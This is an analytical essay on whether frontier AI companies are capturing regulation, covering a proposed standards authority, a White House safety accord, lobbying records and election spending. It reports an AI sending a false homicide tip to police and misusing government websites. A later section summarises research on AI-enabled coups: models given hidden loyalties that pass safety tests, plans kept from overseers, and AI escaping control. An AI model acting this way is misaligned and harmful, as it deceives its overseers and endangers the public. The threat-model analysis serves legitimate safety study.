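OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. According to Mills, it argued that alignment research must keep pace with capabilities and that common standards could make safety evaluations less fragmented.

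Three days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch their standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself.

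The companies first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the other three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If that account is right, the companies that prevented federal oversight were not the ones critics usually accuse of capture. Their opposition would be closer to what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, but the account rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that the public needed that particular regulator.

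The new authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA gets its power from the government. A broker generally has to join before it can deal with the public, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules. The AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal approval of its rules, and nobody had specified how it would enforce its standards. If Congress later made membership compulsory, the incumbents would be running something close to a licensing agency.

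Even a voluntary body could exclude competitors if customers or legislators adopted its standards. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit filled a private standards association's meeting with about 230 new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Many local governments copied the association's code into law, so the vote kept plastic out of much of the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel company could be liable under antitrust law. If a hospital bought only models approved by the authority, the authority's founders would have similar power over their rivals.

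李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but that the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. These developers would avoid the early costs, but they might have no say in standards that could later bind them, including the definition of a frontier model. Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing AI company Cohere, wrote that the safety campaign looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme to let "market-dominant" companies "define the rules and safety standards". Cohere would gain from lighter rules, but the risk Gomez describes is real as long as membership and voting remain undecided.

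The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, made a similar complaint at a Reuters event in September. He called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned that a few companies could end up controlling policy together with the government. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* notes that Lonsdale is a proud shareholder in Anthropic. An oligopoly would presumably make his shares more valuable, so in this respect he was arguing against his own interest. He accepted that safety "is a real thing" but objected to who would have influence over policy. That objection would be weaker if smaller companies, customers and independent scientists held most of the authority's votes.

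### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

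1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

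The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord is not legally binding, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

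The accord does little to restrict competition. It doesn't limit how fast anyone may improve a model, and each company hires its own auditor. The regular meetings carry more risk, because competitors who gather to discuss safety could also start discussing release dates. The government's approval would not protect the companies if that happened. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from oil companies, which said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices.

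The accord gave no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As a vice chair of the president's AI task force, Ferguson, who had doubted the companies' motives, attended the meeting that produced these dates.

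Two weeks before the accord, Karpf argued that auditors of this kind might fail. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic needs the same skills as Anthropic's own staff, and the company advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. The evaluator will depend on Anthropic or its backers if they match that salary, and will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic if nobody does. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

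These objections are strong against auditors whom the audited company chooses and can dismiss, but weaker against evaluators in general, since a levy on all frontier companies could pay the evaluators' salaries and a government agency could assign them. Karpf goes further and says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A joint slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, but outside inspection would also expose its failures, which would help its competitors. Karpf would rather rely on existing law, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability would give each company a reason to be careful without any agreement between them, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

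The government does make some demands of the companies. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. The president's task force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this process "is not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It's unclear what the task force could do to a company that refused, since the accord has no legal force and Congress has not passed a law to give it any.

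## What the companies have lobbied for

If incumbents support regulation to shut out rivals, they should press for binding rules in private as well as in public, especially when a bill is close to passing. A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned in April that Altman's and Amodei's policy ideas might be unrealistic, because Congress had already stalled on privacy and social media. How a company treats a bill that might become law is better evidence of its motives than an essay or a speech.

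Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a count in which the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. But federal filings mostly give the sum spent and the subject, not what the lobbyist asked for. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta about $24 million on all subjects, and it is not possible to tell from those figures whether the money went on stricter rules or looser ones. Finding that out requires looking at the companies' positions on particular laws.

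### Positions on particular laws

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous September, while they were drafting the AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It also objected to wording that could have put many text and image generators in the Act's high-risk class, which carries heavy duties. Legislators later dropped that wording, though they added separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

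OpenAI appears to have asked for strict rules in Washington and loose ones in Brussels. It replied that it had commented on an early draft at the officials' request. These positions could be consistent, since someone could sensibly want a licence for future models that might be dangerous and light rules for GPT-3. Still, no bill existed in Washington when OpenAI asked for the strict rule, while legislators in Brussels were about to vote when it asked for the loose one.

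In 2021, Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that the final law does so, with exceptions. An incumbent trying to exclude open-weight rivals would be unlikely to ask for that exemption. Smaller companies also lobbied for looser rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, then a start-up.

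California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so in 2024 it would have applied mainly to the incumbents. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make the rules instead.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill only if legislators removed a proposed state agency and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Legislators accepted many of its changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. The changes weakened a binding rule that Anthropic then cautiously supported, and they also made compliance easier for any newcomer that reached the $100 million threshold.

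By May 2025 OpenAI no longer supported a licence. Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. DeepSeek had released its cheap R1 model four months earlier, so a licence would have protected OpenAI more than it would have in 2023. The reversal is hard to reconcile with the view that the original request was a plan to exclude rivals, and also with OpenAI's 2023 warnings, because the danger it described then hadn't gone away.

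The companies divided again over SB 53, the Californian bill that did become law. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so it would have benefited immediately, while a new company would first have had to sign the code or an agreement. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying it would formalise what leading developers already did, which implies that Anthropic would have to change little to comply.

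### Overriding state law

The companies have campaigned longest for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Google asked for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency requirement instead.

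The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt in the annual defence bill failed that December. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. It also calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That description is fair when pre-emption comes without federal rules, but pre-emption paired with a strong national standard could leave the public better protected than before.

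Pre-emption is a poor way to keep out newcomers, because complying with one federal law instead of fifty state laws saves a start-up a larger share of its revenue than it saves Google. Large companies' support for pre-emption is therefore much better evidence that they want fewer rules than that they want a barrier to entry.

In 2026 some of the industry came to favor formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report in which executives of frontier companies described the Trump administration's improvised limits on models as more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The executives wanted a proper framework. Officials had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and managed the launch of GPT-5.6 without one, so a wish for predictability explains the change at least as well as a wish to exclude rivals does.

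| Date | Company | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Keep GPT-3 out of the EU's high-risk class | Looser |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | License the most capable models | Stricter; possible barrier |
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | Cut back SB 1047, then guarded support | Looser, then stricter |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Oppose SB 1047 | Looser |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Override state rules | Looser |
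| May 2025 | OpenAI | No required approval before release | Looser |
| June 2025 | Google, Meta | Ban state AI laws for ten years | Looser |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Oppose the ban | Stricter |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Count other agreements as compliance with SB 53 | Looser, mainly for those who have one |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorse SB 53 | Stricter |
| June–November 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory tests and a government power to block models | Stricter; possible barrier |
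| July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Warn officials about powerful open-weight models | Stricter; possible barrier |

In this record, Google and Meta favored looser rules in every position they took, and OpenAI did in five of its seven. The record isn't a random sample, since reporters notice some kinds of lobbying more than others. But three of the four companies have mostly done the opposite of what would be expected if they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors.

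Anthropic fits the theory better, because it has repeatedly asked for binding rules, both in public and in private. The draft bill it circulated in Congress would have been binding, though its rules on evaluators were weak. The warnings of July 2026 are the clearest case of incumbents pressing officials for something that could hurt their cheapest rivals. But OpenAI signed the open letter defending open weights within days, and Anthropic publicly opposed a ban.

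### The rival political funds

The disagreement over state law also produced two networks of super PACs, American political funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook. Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the priorities of Public First's parent group, Public First Action, include making AI companies more transparent, controlling chip exports and opposing pre-emption unless a strong federal standard replaces the state laws.

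Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Molly White's tracker of election filings, shows that the first network had reported raising $80.8 million by early December 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93 percent of the money. The Brockmans gave as individuals rather than for OpenAI, but it would be odd for the company's president to fund a push for light regulation if the company's plan depended on heavy regulation.

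By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At least $59 million of that doesn't appear in any filing the tracker counts. Some of the missing money may be pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

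Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". But a group that gets $40 million for advertising about AI policy can spend its other donations on elections, so the condition matters less than it seems. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

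Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Public First as funded chiefly by Anthropic, but the group's own figures suggest a smaller share. In June it said it had raised over $80 million, and Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). With the July gift, Anthropic's share would be at most 40 percent. But the group doesn't have to disclose its other donors, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also have money in Anthropic.

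Meta set up separate committees. The unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million in one and $20 million in another for California, both dormant. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million, on state races in Texas and Illinois. A large unspent fund can still influence a legislator considering whether to sponsor an AI bill.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on candidates, which implies that the other side spent about $41 million if the two counts cover the same committees. By that estimate, most of the industry's election spending did not support weaker rules, in contrast to its lobbying record.

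More than a quarter of the total went to one congressional primary in New York, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. According to Sledge's analysis of the filings, the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future's side spent over $8.1 million of that, and Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the networks may have punished a legislator without changing how the district's representative votes on AI.

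Success rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. An article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had ten of the eleven backed by Public First Action. Both groups could raise their success rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the crypto and AI money went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

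### What experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues looked for capture by interviewing people who follow AI policymaking. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and members of American, British and EU think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee explained what regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted and how it tried to get it. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, and two others settled any disagreements.

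Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in fifteen interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with legislators, came up in thirteen. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies steer research through funding, and nine covered information management, in which companies choose what to reveal. Donations and gifts came up in only four, though the interviews took place long before Leading the Future existed.

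Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said companies had not yet built a large enough AI business to want to protect it with regulation. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now sell AI to businesses on a very large scale. The cost figures roughly support the second reason for frontier models, but it doesn't apply to cheap models just behind them.

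One former congressional staffer described a subtler motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could fit that description, as could any incumbent's support for standards it helped write.

Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Their evidence is two press reports, one of them Time's story about OpenAI and the AI Act, so the claim adds little independent evidence about that case. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The study is a good record of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but interviews with 17 people, chosen partly through the researchers' contacts, can't show how often each kind of influence succeeds.

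### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, threats to leave a country and officials moving into industry jobs, and looked for signs of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that the researchers and other experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The researchers sampled these stories after narrowing down more than 24,000 search results.

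They found 249 instances, and 89 of the 100 articles contained at least one. Many concerned the framing of public debate, and others concerned companies ignoring existing law or interpreting it to suit themselves. The most common argument in favour of the industry, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and how they labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly the same for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed the differences until they agreed. Birhane and colleagues say they can't show whether any of these mechanisms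 changed a law, so the 249 instances are attempts or opportunities rather than proven cases of capture.

The arguments are better evidence of the lobbying's direction than the total is. Birhane and colleagues grouped them into 11 recurring kinds, such as national competitiveness, inconsistent rules, lawmakers' ignorance and the merits of self-regulation. All 11 favour fewer, later or softer rules. None is that AI is too dangerous for anyone except a few approved companies, although the sample begins in October 2023, the month Ng and LeCun accused companies of making that argument.

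The list of mechanisms may explain part of this. It includes playing down risks and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it, but not seeking a rule that only large companies can afford. The closest entries are two about dominant companies or consortia setting standards. Researchers who label stories from such a list will find attempts to weaken rules more easily than attempts to create barriers to competitors. But the researchers here wrote down the industry's arguments in their own words, so they could have recorded any arguments for a barrier that they saw.

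### Safety work as a reason for voluntary rules

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety to avoid regulation, by presenting their own tests and safety frameworks as a substitute for law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that the main fire runs out of fuel. Their argument is nearly the reverse of the usual accusation, made by critics such as Sacks, that companies use safety to get regulation.

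Their main example is that companies describe evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as rigorous enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, but also call the science behind them too young for detailed laws. Anthropic told California in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had used similar language in a 2023 comment to the American government. Government and academic researchers then help improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy and gives legislators another reason to wait.

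Both claims could be true. A test may be good enough for a company's engineers, who can change it next week, but unsuitable for a statute. Yew and Judge don't say that the safety work is useless. They analyse what companies wrote and what such arguments can do, and don't try to show that the arguments changed a particular legislator's vote. Anthropic has also changed its position since 2024, and its 2026 proposals would make testing compulsory.

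The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, also cited the value of open research when it asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. These exceptions would have loosened the bill for both Meta and much smaller developers, which could have harmed safety while helping competition.

### Why one kind of capture is not evidence of the other

Like Moss and Carpenter, Wei and colleagues count both weakening a needed rule and creating a needless barrier as capture. They note that most people in AI debates use the term only for the older idea of incumbents seeking strict rules, so a critic can easily cite evidence of one kind of capture to prove the other.

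Suppose a bill requires ten safety tests and the industry gets legislators to cut them to six. If the public needs eight, the companies have weakened a necessary rule. If the public needs four, they have improved a bad bill, though perhaps for selfish reasons. Either way, they haven't kept anyone out of the market, since six tests cost a start-up less than ten.

Suppose that the incumbents persuade legislators to cut the number of tests and to accept tests only from auditors that the incumbents have certified. A newcomer might wait a year for an appointment. The rule would then be too weak for safety and also a barrier to entry, so the companies would have captured it in both ways. Evidence that they cut the number of tests would not show who asked for the auditor clause or what it did, so somebody would have to investigate that separately.

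In the available record, companies have mostly weakened rules or tried to. Wei and colleagues' interviews, the arguments that Birhane and colleagues collected, and the positions of three of the four companies all support this. The evidence that companies have raised barriers consists mainly of proposals, and no legislature has passed one that would keep a newcomer out of frontier AI. This is a reason to doubt the claim that the industry as a whole raised barriers up to 2025. It is a weaker reason to dismiss that claim about Anthropic, or about what the companies may ask for next.

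### What Anthropic says it has given up

Amodei responds to the charge by writing that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Recent examples include withholding Mythos Preview from most customers for months and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics such as Karpf reply that a slowdown suits the company in front. If Anthropic is three months ahead and every company stops for six weeks, it is still three months ahead. This is a strong objection to treating support for joint pacing as a sacrifice. It is weaker against the delay that Anthropic imposed on itself, which would cut the same lead to about six weeks. Even so, delaying alone is easier for the leader, which may still be first afterwards, than for the company in second place, which would fall from three months behind to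 four and a half.

Amodei gives another reason not to count the whole delay as a loss. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and other companies copy those practices to compete. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Customers and journalists, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, the company recovers part of what it gives up through talent and reputation. The theory also gives Anthropic a sincere reason to stay ahead, since a leader has more influence on the others. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

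Anthropic's relations with the government are harder to explain as a commercial plan. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei did not seek the Trump administration's favour in the ways technology executives usually do. A company that hoped to control its regulator would probably have tried to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic may have misjudged Washington, but the quarrel cost it sales and is some evidence that it doesn't choose its positions only for profit.

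OpenAI has said since 2024 that it opposes a patchwork of state laws, not regulation as such, and it has supported federal safety requirements. Leading the Future says it is building support for candidates who favour innovation. Neither reply is unreasonable, but both would be more convincing if these groups had backed a specific federal safety law while they were trying to override the states' laws.

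### Money as political power

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders don't think it matters much which fund wins. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are bitter rivals but "fundamentally on the same side politically". In their view, both profit when voters believe that AI is so powerful that controlling it is the world's most important problem. They say OpenAI's allies present American dominance as safety, while Anthropic promotes regulation that suits its image as the careful supplier, and they call both positions "more marketing than principled concern".

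This account infers the companies' motives only from what would benefit them. It also treats the two camps as more alike than they are, since the funds spent tens of millions of dollars opposing each other over whether to keep state laws on reporting dangerous incidents.

Schneier and Sanders's larger argument applies whatever the companies' motives are. They argue that the companies want to capture the value that whole industries now create, including software, design, management and legal services. Wealth on that scale would let a few owners influence the rules for their own business, whichever rules they preferred. Schneier and Sanders consider this concentration of wealth and power a greater danger than the superintelligence scenarios that the funds argue about. The filings give them some support, since four donors could supply nearly all of one network's reported money.

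The 2026 elections are evidence against the simple view that money buys results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes well-funded groups struggling to turn their spending into victories while voters rebelled against data centres. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Voters can evidently resist such spending when they care about an issue and notice who is paying.

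Companies can also use their money in court. Schneier and Sanders describe Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, where local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled because it could not afford the lawsuit. Construction went ahead without the companies having to win an election or change a safety law.

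## Concentrated capability as a safety risk

Some critics would oppose restricting frontier AI to a few companies and governments even if nobody profited from the restriction. They fear that those few could come to dominate everyone else, even if their reasons for keeping the technology to themselves were honest. Supporters of restriction reply that each additional developer increases the chance of a disastrous accident. Both arguments are about safety, and either could be right whether or not anyone has captured a regulator.

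*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey by Grey and Segerie (2025), classes concentration of power as a risk in itself and racing between developers as something that makes every other risk worse. A government that merged the developers to stop the race could therefore reduce the danger from racing but increase the danger from concentrated power.

### The full model and the restricted service

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the case against concentration in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a few months after the first calls for licences. He began the essay as an adversarial review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 24-author paper that discussed licensing.

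Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore let the public have only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while the company's own people keep the full model. They can retrain it for any purpose, study its weights and use it to build a better one. This matters little if AI is only moderately useful, but if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, outsiders will have no way to compete.

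People who want money or power would then go after the full model. A large company or a government could train its own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Criminals and spies could get the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, since a model is only a file of numbers that anyone can copy. Others would look for jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which Howard calls "potentially the most powerful group in the world". The rich and the unscrupulous would end up with powerful AI, leaving law-abiding people to defend themselves with the restricted service.

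Howard's argument, unlike LeCun's, doesn't depend on the fear of AI being overblown. If progress stalls, he says, a licence is unnecessary and some company may capture a fairly valuable market, which society can live with. The policy does the most harm if progress continues, the scenario that worries its supporters, because the licence then creates a dangerous imbalance of power.

Theft complicates this argument. If model weights are easy to steal, no group keeps its advantage for long, and the main danger is what the thieves do with them. Security good enough to stop the thieves reduces that danger but lets the advantage last. Howard would avoid this tradeoff by supporting open models. That would give thieves the technology too, but he trusts that the many people using it to protect others will outmatch them.

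He would also regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, for example by requiring disclosure and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He reasons that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. That reasoning is harder to rely on now that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Howard could count an internal test as a use, but a law that applied only to hospitals and power stations would not have covered it.

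Howard also wrote that "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at less than 1 percent. By November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Faster progress weakens his case for waiting, but it also adds weight to his warning about the people who have the full model.

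### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Howard says that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience, but does not explain how a company or an official would take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that question in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials carry out decrees and engineers keep the networks running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev had the defence minister and the head of the KGB on their side, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

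Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways. First, a head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look sensible, since the AI would be cheaper and faster. But armies teach soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an AI trained only to obey its commander would not refuse them. The leader wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when other units didn't intervene.

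The leaders of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty to themselves into their model. The model would serve customers normally and pass its safety tests, then act for the leaders when it got the chance, perhaps after the armed forces had installed it in their equipment. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so the leaders might need to tamper with only one generation.

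The third route is exclusive access, which requires no tampering. A few people who controlled a much stronger model than anyone else had could use it to plan strategy, find flaws in military networks, design weapons or win over the public. With enough chips, they could run a very large number of copies of an expert adviser, none of which would leak the plan, while an ordinary plotter has only a handful of trusted advisers.

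All of this is reasoning about future AI, and the 1991 example shows only what AI would have to replace. Governments could decline to give AI command of weapons, and a usurper would still face courts, foreign governments and a hostile public. But the argument requires only a few people with enough access inside a company, even if the company as a whole is not wicked. Those people would have to trust the AI to seize power for them while hiding the plan from the staff who would normally check its behaviour, so an attempted coup could end with the AI in control.

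Employees still have influence because a company that needs its engineers has to listen to them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe how staff made Greg Brockman give way. But a threat to resign becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had already considered the extreme case of concentration in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They asked what would change if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as they would under the national and allied project proposals. AGI roughly means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

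Merging the companies into one project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and a company that wants to seem more responsible than the others may publish its safety research.

The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips in one project could lengthen the American lead, which would let the project slow down later, when the AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

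The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence services, but it would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to stop criminals from stealing weights than to stop China, which has the skill to try and would have a stronger reason to.

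They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the outsiders best able to recognise and expose wrongdoing. A company with competitors has to sell its best AI or lose customers, while a sole project could keep its best AI and give the public a much weaker version. The project and the government would also grow closer, because a president has limited time and can supervise one project much more closely than five.

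The designers of a single project could add safeguards, such as letting several private companies adapt its models and sell access, or forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these safeguards would last, because a powerful project could drop a policy more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. They conclude that a merger is "probably net bad" but that no one should feel very confident about it.

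Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from that cause below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50 percent, and thought a merger would slow the race, could accept every mechanism they describe and still want the merger. They also acknowledge that government might be unable to regulate several racing companies, or that only a single project could be secure enough.

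Belfield's more favourable view of an allied project came from comparing it with other huge projects, while Hadshar and Davidson compared a merger with several competing companies. The difference matters if rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson don't expect that. If the AI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also makes a monopoly harder to create.

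Several developers may be less independent than they look if they rely on the same chip suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies each, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A government that controlled a crucial chip supplier would have influence over every developer that depended on it.

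### Why more developers can mean more danger

The case for keeping the number of frontier developers small begins with the risk that each one adds. Any developer might make a model that escapes control, leave its weights poorly protected or sell access to a customer who misuses it. Good safety work at other companies doesn't prevent these failures. An attacker looking for help with a biological weapon, for example, can try every company's model and needs only one with weak safeguards.

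This happens even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges for themselves whether the step is good. The group will take the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

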